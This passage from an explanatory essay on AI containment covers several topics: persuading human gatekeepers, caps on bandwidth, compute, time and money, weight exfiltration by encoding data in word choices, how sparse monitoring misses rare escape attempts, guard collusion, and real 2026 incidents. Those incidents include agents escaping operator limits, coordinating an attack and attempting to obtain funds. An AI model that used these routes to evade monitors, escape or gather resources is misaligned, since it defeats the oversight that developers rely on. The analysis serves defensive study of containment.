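| Ordinary participants | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| AI limited to human length and speed | About 10 points | 4.2 points |

The last row matters most for containment. The unrestricted AI wrote an average of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, which is why Hackenburg and colleagues think its advantage comes from the amount of information it can supply. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones,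 and participants were largely unable to tell them apart.

So a simple external limit removed the AI's advantage over experts, but the limited version was still as persuasive as a coached champion debater. A company that wouldn't let a hostile champion debater talk to its gatekeepers all day should probably be wary of the limited AI too.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, more than three times the 6.6 pence increase from professional canvassers.

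When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect on opinion, or any effect on donations from either the AI or the humans. This fading would matter less for a gatekeeper, who only has to stay persuaded long enough to let the AI out.

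These participants were survey volunteers with little at stake, and moving someone's view of a policy by 13 points is much easier than getting a trained employee to break a rule. A gatekeeper would also know that the other party is an AI and could ask a colleague for advice. But gatekeepers might talk to the same system for months, and future systems may be more persuasive than the ones in the study. It therefore seems reasonable to treat gatekeepers as a possible weak point in containment, without assuming that a clever enough AI could persuade anyone to do anything.

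### Containment as a laboratory

In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) design containers for AI but write that containment "is not a long-term solution for AI safety." They regard it as a tool for testing systems while developers look for something more robust. That could be a system that learns what people value and acts on it, or a corrigible system, which helps its developers find and fix its faults or at least doesn't resist. The three researchers think an AI with both properties wouldn't need a container, but that developers are very unlikely to build one correctly on the first attempt.

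A system is easier to contain during testing than in everyday use. Testers may need it for only a few days, and they can learn something from a narrow output. A business wants the system to do useful work for years, often with access to customers and other machines. Developers can therefore isolate a system much more strictly in the laboratory, although one that passes its tests there may still behave differently once deployed.

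In their earlier paper, the same researchers divide containment into three grades by how burdensome it is. Light containment is about as much trouble as adding a software library to a project. Medium containment noticeably slows the system or its developers. Heavy containment, such as allowing only a few multiple-choice answers, severely limits what anyone can do with the system. In 2016, they thought AI research needed only light containment, but expected it would not be enough for systems that can improve themselves.

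Babcock and colleagues also worry that a container could be secure in principle but too awkward to use. Researchers with a deadline might then disable an important protection, much as the engineer's colleagues might open the route to save five hours a day. Babcock's group therefore wants the people who build containers to test them with AI researchers, using the software those researchers already work with.

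## What can limits on computing power, bandwidth, time and money guarantee?

Resource limits are usually easier to work with than isolation. An agent with two hours and a $20 account can do its job normally until either runs out, and nobody has to vet its answers or carry files into a locked room. Resource limits also appeal to people who distrust predictions about how an AI will behave, because a technician can check a limit of 1 megabit a second with a meter, without having to predict whether the AI will misuse the network.

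But a meter measures only how much of a resource a system used. Some harm is still possible within any cap that leaves the system able to do useful work.

| Resource | What the cap bounds | Who enforces it | Harm still possible within the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Total arithmetic that goes into making a model | Governments, through chip makers and data centres | Misuse of existing models, or of new ones that need less arithmetic |
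| Running computation | Arithmetic per second while a model works | The data centre's operator | A short piece of malicious code |
| Bandwidth | Data leaving per second | The network's operator | A leaked password or a dangerous instruction |
| Time | Length of a run | The software that schedules runs | Damage in the first minute, or a program that keeps running elsewhere |
| Money | Spending from the system's accounts | The bank or payment company | Anything free, or anything the system buys with stolen money |

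A cap also doesn't change what the system is trying to do, unlike a built-in decision rule that limits its effort. An agent limited to $20 may look for a way to get more.

Time caps weaken as systems get faster. If an agent works 100 times as fast as a person, a two-hour limit lets it do 200 hours of human work, or five working weeks. One remedy is to cap speed as well.

### Copying a model through a narrow link

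Bandwidth caps work best for protecting very large files, such as a model's weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. An outsider could steal them, and so could the model itself if it gained access to the file.

Suppose a model's weights take up 1 terabyte (8 trillion bits) and the only link out of the data centre carries 1 megabit (1 million bits) a second. Copying the weights out would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. Over an ordinary office link of 1 gigabit a second, it would take a little over two hours.

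The delay helps only if somebody notices the copying. If the defenders have a 5% chance of spotting it each day, independently of other days, the thief has less than a 1% chance of getting through all 93 days. If their daily chance is 1%, the thief succeeds 39% of the time. The thief can also round the weights so that they take up a quarter of the space, which cuts the time to 23 days but usually lowers the model's quality somewhat.

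The bandwidth cap has to cover the whole site. If 10,000 servers each have their own limit of 1 megabit per second, a thief who controls all of them can send a ten-thousandth of the weights from each and finish in about 13 minutes.

One megabit a second is enough to send text to about 5,000 people reading at once, but large AI services need far more. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the data flowing in and out of a provider's data centres often totals hundreds of gigabytes a day. A thief who has hacked the servers could hide the model's weights in that traffic by subtly changing the wording of ordinary replies so that each word choice encodes part of the file.

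One defence against stealing a model through its replies is to rerun a sample of them on a separate, trusted machine. A model picks each word partly at random, but a machine with the same random seed should pick almost the same words, so unexplained differences suggest tampering. In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, a thief trying to avoid detection could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity. For a one-terabyte model on a busy service, the estimated time needed for the theft rises from about a day to more than 200 days.

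Rinberg and colleagues note that the method protects against tampered servers, but not against a model that reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour. If the model itself produced words that encoded its weights, the trusted machine would produce the same words and detect no mismatch, so the check is weakest against the kind of system that most needs containing.

A stricter approach caps the total data that ever leaves the data centre. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* suggests that a developer's best model might generate roughly as many tokens, or fragments of words, over its lifetime as it has parameters. If customers were going to use it much more, the developer would have done better to spend more on training. The post also suggests keeping a copy of a weaker model both inside and outside the data centre. The data centre then has to send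 only what the weaker model fails to predict, which might take a tenth of a bit per token.

A one-terabyte model might have 500 billion parameters. On these assumptions, everything it ever writes would fit into about 6 gigabytes, less than 1% of the size of its weights. A cap on total outgoing data slightly above that would prevent anyone from stealing the weights through the network, however long they took.

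But these assumptions are optimistic. The post, whose author claims no expertise in security, gives the idea about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break into the building, and a 60% chance of being a useful defence even without such a guarantee. The post predates GPT-5, and today's agents write a great deal of text as they work, although much of it could stay inside the data centre. A hacker could also use the model inside the data centre without stealing the weights.

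### What Anthropic has said about its caps

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used bandwidth caps. Its *Activating ASL3 protections*, which accompanied Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the environments that hold model weights. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make undetected copying very difficult, which implies that they weren't yet low enough.

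In its full report on those protections, Anthropic called the bandwidth cap more experimental than its other controls. The company said that introducing the cap had forced it to work out what data was leaving its systems, and that it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

By February 2026, Anthropic was describing the cap as a way to make copying "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. It also required staff with privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour, which gives a thief less time to use a stolen login. But it said its protections were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or nation-state attackers with novel methods.

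*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's next risk report, says that the bandwidth cap was still on Anthropic's list of ten notable controls. Anthropic had redacted caveats about six of the ten without saying which. It may have good reason to keep such details from thieves, but outsiders who don't know the rate or the exceptions can't repeat the 93-day calculation for Claude. They have to trust the company, which removes much of the appeal of a numerical limit.

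Anthropic's views on full isolation have changed quickly. In May 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October 19, it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had also built a prototype that checks whether text leaving its systems comes from a particular set of weights.

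Even a strict bandwidth cap does little to stop small amounts of data from getting out. A 10-kilobyte malicious program would pass through a 1-megabit-per-second link in less than a tenth of a second, and a stolen password would take even less time.

### Caps on training and running computation

The largest proposed caps apply to whole countries. Researchers measure an AI model's computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. A cap on training computation limits the total FLOP, while a cap on running computation limits FLOP per second and so restricts how fast a finished model can work or how many copies can run at once.

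The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), wants to stop developers from building systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous all at once. He gives the example of capping the computation used to train a system at 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP) and the rate used to run it at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so the running cap equals about 100,000 of these chips at full speed, which would take 116 days to reach the training cap.

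Aguirre's counting rules close some loopholes. For example, a developer might train a small model on the output of a large one, a method called distillation, and report only the computation used for the small one. *Keep the Future Human* counts both. When developers adapt an existing model, it also counts the computation that went into the original.

To verify the caps, Aguirre would have chips report their use to an international agency. The essay also describes metered licences, which allow a set amount of running time or computation before the user needs new permission. An authority could switch a model off by withholding the next licence. Developers could also prove cryptographically which code, data and computation went into a training run.

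The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work on superintelligence, has proposed a much lower cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Scher and colleagues would rather set the limit too low than too high, because nobody knows how much training makes a system dangerous.

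| | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Limit on running | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Inspectors check what the chips are running |
| Chips outside monitored sites | Registration of chips and their locations | No cluster above the equivalent of 16 H100s |
| Main means of verification | Usage reports, licences and cryptographic proofs | Tracking of chips, physical inspection and intelligence work |

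By 2025, companies had already released some models whose training exceeded MIRI's cap. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A training run at the cap also isn't very expensive. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* says that a customer can rent enough computing power for one with very little wait, for up to tens of millions of dollars.

The 16-chip rule is meant to make cheating slow. Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum speed would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only about two weeks to reach 10²², the level at which monitoring starts. Scher and colleagues would therefore have the coalition locate existing chips and track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would have physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant ways for the chips to report their activity.

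Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals of this kind. They think governments could reliably control chips in known facilities, because inspectors can cut the power as a last resort. New chips are also fairly easy to track, since one company makes almost all the advanced processors and only three make the fast memory they need. Finding chips that are already hidden is much harder, and their comparison lists no measures for this in Aguirre's plan.

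Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At the same power per chip, a cluster of 16 would use about as much power as two electric showers, so inspectors would have to find it through sales records, informants or tip-offs. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, using public sources, located the facilities housing only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. However, it traced more than three-quarters of the chips to the companies that owned them, and governments could demand records that Epoch AI can't see.

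### How better algorithms weaken a fixed cap

A cap on computation limits a model's abilities only indirectly. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a fixed cap allows more capable models every year. If efficiency triples each year, after three years the same amount of computation can achieve what would have taken 27 (3³) times as much at the start. If it improves sixfold each year, the multiple is 216 (6³).

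Estimates of *g* vary widely. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a yearly gain of about 2.8 times (range 1.8 to 5.3). Over three years, the effective computation available under a fixed cap would grow 6 times at the low end of that range and nearly 150 times at the high end. Their data ended in 2023, before developers trained models to reason at length, so the current rate could be higher than any of these.

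Progress could also be slower for the small training runs that a cap would still allow. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that many of the measured gains come from methods that help much more at large scale, and that small models have improved far more slowly. If they are right, a low cap would lose its effect more slowly than a high one.

The usual reply is that governments can lower the cap. Scher and colleagues allow for changes to their thresholds, and Aguirre would let the international agency reduce his as algorithms improve. This works in principle, but the lower limits would soon be hard to put into practice. The table shows how far MIRI's limits would have to fall after three years to hold AI capabilities to what they allow now.

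| Yearly gain | Value of a fixed cap after three years | Training cap that offsets it | Size of cluster that offsets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 6 times | 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.7 H100s |
| 3 times | 27 times | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 0.6 of an H100 |
| 6 times | 216 times | 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 0.07 of an H100 |

With threefold gains, a single H100 would exceed the limit. With sixfold gains, a high-end gaming card would exceed the cluster limit, and the coalition would have to ban training runs that now need no approval. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detecting hidden chips becomes intractable as the threshold falls, while the rest of enforcement remains possible but costs more. A government can therefore lower the limit, but at some point it can no longer verify compliance.

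Lowering the cap also doesn't remove models that developers trained under the old one. If someone has published the weights, people can keep running those models.

Efficiency can't improve forever, but it seems to be far from its limit. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that better software could make computation about a trillion times more effective, possibly more. It also estimates that a lifetime of human learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, which happens to be MIRI's cap. Both estimates are very rough. Still, if software ever learned as efficiently as a brain, a training run within the cap could be enough for it to learn as much as a person does in a lifetime.

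Scher and colleagues expect this problem, so their proposed agreement would restrict research into better algorithms as well as the size of training runs. That could slow the erosion considerably. But research is harder to measure than chips, so inspectors would have to rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) says that the computation needed to train dangerous models may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. Such a threshold wouldn't go out of date as that computation falls. However, somebody would have to test what each model can do, and a model might hide its abilities. One of the main reasons for preferring a cap on computation was to avoid having to judge a model's abilities.

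### Many small budgets

Caps usually apply to a single agent, account or cluster, but several of these may work together. If a company runs 1,000 agents and gives each of them two hours and $20, the group has 2,000 hours and $20,000. Each agent can stay within its limits while the group does something nobody would have allowed a single agent to do.

How much they gain depends on the task. A thousand agents can divide up a list of possible passwords and search it almost 1,000 times as fast as one. Other tasks contain steps that have to wait for earlier ones. If a share *s* of the work can't be divided, *n* agents can speed it up by a factor of at most

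1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

When *s* is 10%, a thousand agents are only about ten times as fast as one, and adding more barely helps. The formula leaves out the time agents spend coordinating, which would reduce the gain further.

The same gap affects national caps. One cluster of 16 H100s would need about four years to reach MIRI's training limit, but 48 such clusters could reach it in a month if they worked together without delays. Clusters in different buildings would be slower because they have to exchange data constantly during training. Better methods for training across distant sites would reduce that disadvantage. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives such methods as an example of research an agreement might need to ban, because they would endanger verification.

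The obvious way to keep agents from pooling their individual limits is to limit the group's total use. A company can do this for all the agents on its own account, and it can restrict the messages they exchange. Limiting copies that run at different companies is much harder, since nobody sees the total. The messages can also be short, because an agent that has found the right password only needs to send a few characters. In July 2026, large numbers of OpenAI's agents coordinated in a real attack, so pooling isn't purely hypothetical, though nobody has measured how much it can weaken a limit.

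### Large harms on a small budget

A single agent with a strict budget may still be able to do a lot of damage by using mostly other people's equipment. In 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a small program that copied itself from machine to machine across the early internet. It disrupted several thousand computers, perhaps a tenth of all those online. A cap on the machine where it started would have made almost no difference, because each infected computer supplied the resources to spread it further.

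Spending limits have a similar weakness, because many harmful actions need little more than registering an account or offering a change to an open-source program, which usually costs nothing. An agent might also try to raise money, and a spending cap offers little protection if the agent can open an account that its operators don't know about. After Anthropic disclosed security incidents involving its models, Rep. Casar's office asked in a follow-up letter how one of the models attempted to obtain funds and how close it came to succeeding. The letter doesn't establish what happened.

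A cap can rule out a harm only if the harm needs more than the cap allows. Engineers can use simple division to work out the minimum needed to steal a one-terabyte file. Nobody knows the minimum for most other harms, and a more capable system may find a way to cause them with fewer resources.

### Limits that nobody has to enforce

People who are less worried about this point out that even a very intelligent system would face physical delays. Cells take time to grow, and a new drug needs trials that may last years. An AI could choose better experiments and run more of them at once, but it would still have to wait for the results. Unlike a cap, these delays don't need anyone to enforce them.

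Manufacturing is also slow. Epoch AI puts the lead time for a new chip factory at four to five years, and associates this bottleneck with investment of around $300 billion. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examines other constraints on training, including electricity supply and a speed limit set by unavoidable delays in the computation. Acquiring far more computing power than the world has today would therefore take a system years and a great deal of money, and its purchases would be hard to hide.

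This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could build a vast industrial base overnight, but it is less reassuring about an AI that takes over what already exists. The world has millions of advanced AI chips, and an AI could use a hacked data centre without building anything. Attacking software doesn't require a laboratory either. The attacker can often test an attack on a copy of the target, see within seconds why it failed and try again.

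## Why are external limits called brittle, and how good are the replies?

Critics call external limits brittle because of this kind of trial and error. A limit blocks the routes its designer thought of. If a capable system still has a goal that the limit blocks, it will search for a route the designer missed.

Suppose a sandbox has 1,000 possible ways out and its designer has blocked 990 of them. A program that tries one at random fails 99% of the time, but a program that can try them all unnoticed always gets out. The share of routes blocked is therefore a poor guide to how well the sandbox will hold a system that searches for a way out.

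### The nearest unblocked strategy

Suppose a library asks an AI to increase the number of loans. The AI cuts the loan period from three weeks to one, so slow readers have to borrow the same book several times. The librarians ban loans shorter than three weeks. The AI complies but abolishes renewals, so slow readers still have to return the book and borrow it again. When the librarians require renewals, the AI starts buying novels in three-volume editions. Loans rise each time, though nobody reads more.

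Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an AI that ranks some action *X* highest, and developers who add a penalty *P* that they think covers everything like *X*. The AI may then choose *X*′, the most similar action that doesn't trigger the penalty. In the library example, *X* is the one-week loan, *P* is the rule against short loans, and *X*′ is the three-week loan without renewals.

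When an AI is barred from one behaviour, the behaviour it switches to is often about as bad. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains that the AI probably chose the banned behaviour because it scored well, and a close variant is likely to score nearly as well.

Yudkowsky expects the problem when an AI is searching for actions that achieve some result, the setting is too complicated for anyone to list every similar action, and the developers lack a complete definition of a good result. In noughts and crosses, for example, a rule against playing in the centre leaves no loophole, because anyone can check the other eight squares. A library has far more possible policies than that, and "more reading" is harder to define than "more loans".

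People also find ways around laws. After the European Union capped bankers' bonuses in 2014, several banks started paying senior staff "allowances" that they didn't count as bonuses. *Nearest unblocked strategy* warns that people obeying the law are a poor analogy for an algorithm, but treats such cases as evidence that this happens in practice.

Yudkowsky's argument is about penalties inside an AI's goals, so it also applies to built-in limits that consist of a list of prohibitions. Barriers have a further weakness because they leave the AI's goal unchanged. An AI has no reason to remove a penalty that is part of its goal. But if the library's software merely rejects short loans, the AI's goal still favors them, and altering the software becomes another way to get them.

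One reader of *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* objected that people who write patches for today's systems know those systems well enough to write fairly general patches. AISI's one-sentence rule about scope is some evidence for this, since it prevented most of GPT-6 Astra's attacks. But it didn't prevent all of them, so even a general patch can be a weak barrier.

### Strategies that people can't foresee or detect

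The librarians could at least see each trick and respond to it. Carlsmith worries more about strategies that people couldn't have anticipated, which would get past a barrier, and strategies that they can't recognise even as an AI carries them out, which would get past a monitor. He finds it "extremely plausible" that some of a superintelligence's strategies would fit both descriptions.

Even a defender as clever as the attacker may lose. Carlsmith gives the example of two equally skilled robbers, one trying to steal a painting from a museum and the other trying to protect it. The defender could think of any one way to steal the painting, but there may be far too many ways to block them all.

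Even if inspectors would recognise bad behaviour on seeing it, they may check too few actions to find it. If they check one action in a thousand at random, and an AI needs only five bad actions to escape, there is a 99.5% chance (0.999⁵) that they check none of the five. To have a 99% chance of checking at least one, they would need to check about 60% of the AI's actions.

Checks may also be too slow. If the escape takes 1,000 bad actions, the same inspectors have a 63% chance of checking at least one. But the AI might take all 1,000 within a few minutes, while the person who has to respond to the alert is asleep.

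If inspectors check everything a new system does at first and relax later, they could miss rare escape attempts. An AI that tries to escape on one job in 100,000, chosen at random, has a 99% chance of completing its first 1,000 jobs with a clean record, but it would still make about ten attempts in a million jobs.

Carlsmith considers scarcity and slowness "less fundamental" than the problem of superhuman strategies. Developers with AI monitors they trust can mostly solve both by spending more on computing power. He also mentions cases where stopping the system is dangerous, such as when an AI is helping to fight a war, but thinks there is usually a safe way to stop.

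Chin and colleagues describe a more general requirement, which they call requisite variety. Staying in control requires enough capacity and reach, and fast enough reactions, to deal with whatever gets in the way. For example, a guard who needs an hour to respond cannot stop an attack that takes a minute, even if the guard understands the attack perfectly.

This raises the question of whether only another superintelligence could restrain a superintelligence. Carlsmith expects people to need superhuman help of some kind. He considers it plausible but unproven that this help must come from another superintelligent agent, because a group of weaker or more specialised AI systems might be enough. If it must, external limits can't replace self-restraint, because the AI doing the restraining could side with the one it restrains, and developers would have to rely on its self-restraint.

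Developers can try to stop AI guards from colluding with the system they are watching by restricting communication between them, rewording the system's output to destroy hidden messages, and planting fake attacks to see whether the guards report them. Planted attacks work better on guards than on the system itself, because a disloyal system can behave well almost all the time and still escape once. A disloyal guard has to let every real attack through, so it will also let through any fake that it can't tell from a real one. Even so, Carlsmith calls relying on untrusted guards to contain a superintelligence "extremely dicey".

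### Why adding layers helps less than it seems

Developers can also respond to the weakness of one barrier by adding others. If five barriers fail independently, each 1% of the time, all five fail together once in ten billion times (0.01⁵), which seems safe enough for almost any purpose.

But suppose each barrier fails 1% of the time, and a tenth of those failures come from a cause that defeats all five at once. All five then fail together about once in a thousand times, which is ten million times as often as if their failures were independent.

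| Number of barriers | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 999 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 |

The second barrier provides nearly all the benefit, and the next three add almost nothing. To reach one in a million, developers would have to make sure that no more than one failure in 10,000 had a shared cause. They would struggle to show this by testing, for the same reason that NASA's researchers couldn't show that separately written versions of a program fail independently.

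Physical safeguards have failed together from a single cause. In 2011, the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had 13 emergency diesel generators, and one tsunami left only one able to supply power. In a company's sandbox, the shared weakness might be an administrator's password that controls the firewall, the permissions and the logs.

Shared causes of failure matter more when a system is looking for a way out. Unlike a tsunami, a capable AI that finds five barriers will look for one password that opens them all. Developers therefore gain more by making barriers different, with separate staff, suppliers and passwords, than by adding another of the same kind.

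*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) relies almost entirely on the systems being independent of one another. Many superintelligences sit in separate boxes and check each other's proofs of alignment, with no people involved. Similarly, if two students say a flat tyre made them miss an exam, a teacher can ask each one separately which tyre it was. If they are lying and can't talk to each other, they will probably give different answers. But both might name the most obvious tyre, and AI systems with similar training could agree on a falsehood in the same way.

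The proposal also assumes that developers already know how to box a superintelligence and how to make the systems different enough, so it doesn't answer the objection that external limits are brittle. Negozio lists the combined risk of escape from many boxes as a limitation. If 100 boxes each have an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 63%.

The same arithmetic applies over time. A container with a 1% chance of failing each year has a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of holding for thirty years, which leaves a 26% chance of at least one breach. If ten developers run equally good containers, the chance of at least one breach among them over the same period is 95%. Keeping the chance for a single container below 1% over thirty years would require a yearly chance of failure of about 1 in 3,000.

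These figures assume that the yearly risk stays the same. If it starts at 1% and doubles every year because the systems inside become more capable, the cumulative chance of a breach passes 50% in the sixth year. If defenders halve the risk every year instead, the cumulative chance never exceeds 2%. The same arithmetic applies to the risk that a system's self-restraint fails.

### How people loosen the limits

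People can also weaken limits without the AI doing anything to cause it. An engineer might open a route through the containment to save time, a manager might decide that inspections cost too much, or a company might drop a rule that its rivals don't follow.

Anthropic's pledge to pause is a well-documented example. In the first version of its safety policy, published in 2023, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. On February 24, 2026, it replaced that policy with one that makes the commitment depend on what its competitors do.

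Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. First, the capability levels had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the stricter protections would be very hard for one company to achieve alone.

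Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) emphasises competition, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a company statement that also cites "heightened competition".

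This argument could be right, since a careful developer that stops may lose its influence over how others build AI. But every developer can use the same argument, and if they all do, they will all loosen their limits. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it described had not yet arisen, so it changed the pledge before competition had forced it to choose.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change posted the same day, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. This reasonably answers the charge of bad faith, but it supports the charge of brittleness, because a company can remove a limit it has imposed on itself.

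However, the pledge was a rule about when to stop, and changing it didn't remove any barriers. Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its existing protections. It also said it would still delay development in some circumstances, including when it is clearly ahead of its competitors and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That obligation ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

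Nine months later, on November 30, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next one by six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Scripps News) reports that the company described the delays as costly and said no safety incident had prompted the postponement. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei might extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

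*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on news of the pause. This is evidence against the view that competition always penalises restraint, though one day's share price is weak evidence about what would happen during a longer pause.

According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. A six-week delay therefore uses up a substantial part of a typical lead, and a year-long pause would probably use up all of it. Once the lead was gone, Anthropic's policy would no longer oblige it to delay on the grounds that it is ahead.

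Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. External limits reduce the need for an AI to restrain itself, but unless a law requires them, they depend on the company's willingness to accept limits on what it does.

### The defender chooses the environment

Defenders have an advantage because they design the environment the AI works in. Instead of listing what an AI may not do, they can list the few things it may do and block everything else. Yudkowsky recommends this approach to the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy. If a library's AI could only choose which of ten approved posters to display, it couldn't change loan periods.

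Defenders can also test their defences and repair the weaknesses they find. Carlsmith suggests that if an escape would take five steps, a team of testers can attempt each step separately, so that a success never leads to a real escape. Mathur reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a number Amodei considers representative of what AI tools are finding across the industry.

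That is encouraging, because the same abilities that help an AI escape can help defenders fix the flaws first. But it also means Anthropic, a leading AI company, had been working with more than 18,000 security issues. If it found 99% of them, about 180 remain. Most of these may be harmless, but a single one might be enough for an AI to escape.

A short list of approved actions, like the medical AI's list of replies, can contain a system of any capability if people can check everything those actions could lead to. Once the list includes a general tool, such as permission to write and run code, defenders keep their advantage only while testers are better than the system at finding unintended uses of that tool. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face suggests that some systems have already passed that point in hacking against ordinary defences.

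### Verified parts

Despite the undecidability results, engineers can prove that a small part of a container, such as a firewall, works as intended. The proof holds however capable the system inside becomes. If the firewall is proven never to forward data to an unlisted address, no message from a superintelligence can make it do so.

The proof does not cover some risks, such as a fault in the processor or a technician who can edit the list. A more capable system is more likely to find and exploit these. Verifying the software therefore stops being enough roughly when a system can match the best human security experts, who discover processor flaws such as Meltdown and Spectre.

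The difficulty of protecting model weights from theft is a rough benchmark for containment. In a report cited by Anthropic, the research organisation RAND says the level of security needed to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking institutions is "currently not possible". The comparison is loose because those attackers would be trying to get in, while a contained AI would be trying to get out. But an AI with similar skills would already be inside, and it is hard to see why it would be easier to stop.

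### Surviving a breach

The 26% is the chance of a breach over thirty years, and a breach may do little harm. An agent that escapes its sandbox may reach only another barrier, and the developer can shut the agent down and fix the fault. If only one breach in a hundred led to catastrophe, the thirty-year chance of catastrophe would be about 0.3%.

Strengthening defenses outside the container can also make serious harm less likely. Carlsmith's examples include better cybersecurity, better protection against biological attacks, and international arrangements for responding to a rogue AI.

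He also points out that imperfect limits can still deter an AI by making an escape less likely to succeed. They can deter even a superintelligence, but only if it has something to lose or finds its ordinary work acceptable. An AI that cares only about what it would gain by escaping might try even with a 4% chance of success.

The possibility of recovery is a strong reply for systems that people can find and switch off after an escape. It is much weaker once an AI can copy itself to other machines, pay for its own computing power and avoid detection, because the first breach could then be permanent. To do this, an AI would need to be better at hiding than people are at finding it, but it wouldn't have to be superintelligent.

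### Limits that only have to last a while

The thirty-year calculation mostly doesn't apply if external limits are temporary. A container with a 1% yearly chance of failure has only about a 3% chance of failing within three years. Carlsmith hopes to use contained systems for safety research. This depends on a period when AI systems can greatly improve humanity's defences but are too weak to overpower humanity given the available safeguards.

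This reply accepts that the limits will fail eventually, so it depends on whether the research is finished first. It is strongest for systems around human-level ability, which can do useful research but whose tricks people can still mostly recognise. Nobody knows how wide that range of ability is. Carlsmith warns that an AI's abilities are likely to be uneven, so a system that is only average at safety research might already be superhuman at hacking. In that case, developers would need their strongest limits before the system could do much to help replace those limits.

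Developers also have to use the time well. If a contained system is profitable and hasn't escaped, its owner may see little reason to fund research that would make containment less important. A competitor's new model can then shorten the deadline from years to months.

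## What did the containment failures of 2026 show?

Until 2026, arguments about AI escapes were based mostly on thought experiments and laboratory tests. That year, agents run by two leading developers and a government institute got past limits their operators had relied on, and some broke into the systems of real companies. These agents were far weaker than the superintelligence Bostrom had in mind, but their escapes are evidence about both containment and self-control, because they show how the limits failed and whether the agents held back afterwards.

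### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

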